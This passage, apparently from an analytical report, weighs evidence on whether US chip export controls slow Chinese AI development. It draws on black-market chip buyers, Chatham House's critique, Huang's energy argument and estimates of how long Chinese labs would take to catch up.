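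The black market is also a poor substitute for normal supply. Wu and Olcott report that China's leading AI companies can't legally order smuggled chips or get Nvidia's support for them, and that companies with operations abroad mostly avoid these chips. The main buyers are independent data-centre operators. Their projects are much smaller than the biggest ones elsewhere, so they are less suited to training large models.

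Chatham House argues that chip controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. It notes that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, and that DeepSeek released a strong model at a far lower price than its American competitors. It also thinks getting AI into wide use matters as much as building the best model. But it concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and better methods help American companies too.

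Huang argues instead that Chinese companies could use more of their less efficient chips because China has so much green energy. This would be a good reply if Huawei could make enough of those chips.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because controls can reduce a country's computing power without preventing its best lab from building an excellent model. The effect has probably also changed over time. In 2024, renting an A100 server cost less in China than in the United States, so the controls can't have raised costs much for companies that were content with older chips. By mid-2026 that discount had disappeared.

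Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if American developers stopped. A moderate chip shortage would produce roughly the same gap at the sixfold rate. But American companies also had a head start and more money, so it is unclear how much of the gap the controls caused. Chinese companies probably trained many of their 2026 models on chips they had bought or rented before the shortage. If the shortage slows them down, the effect should be clearer in their 2027 models.
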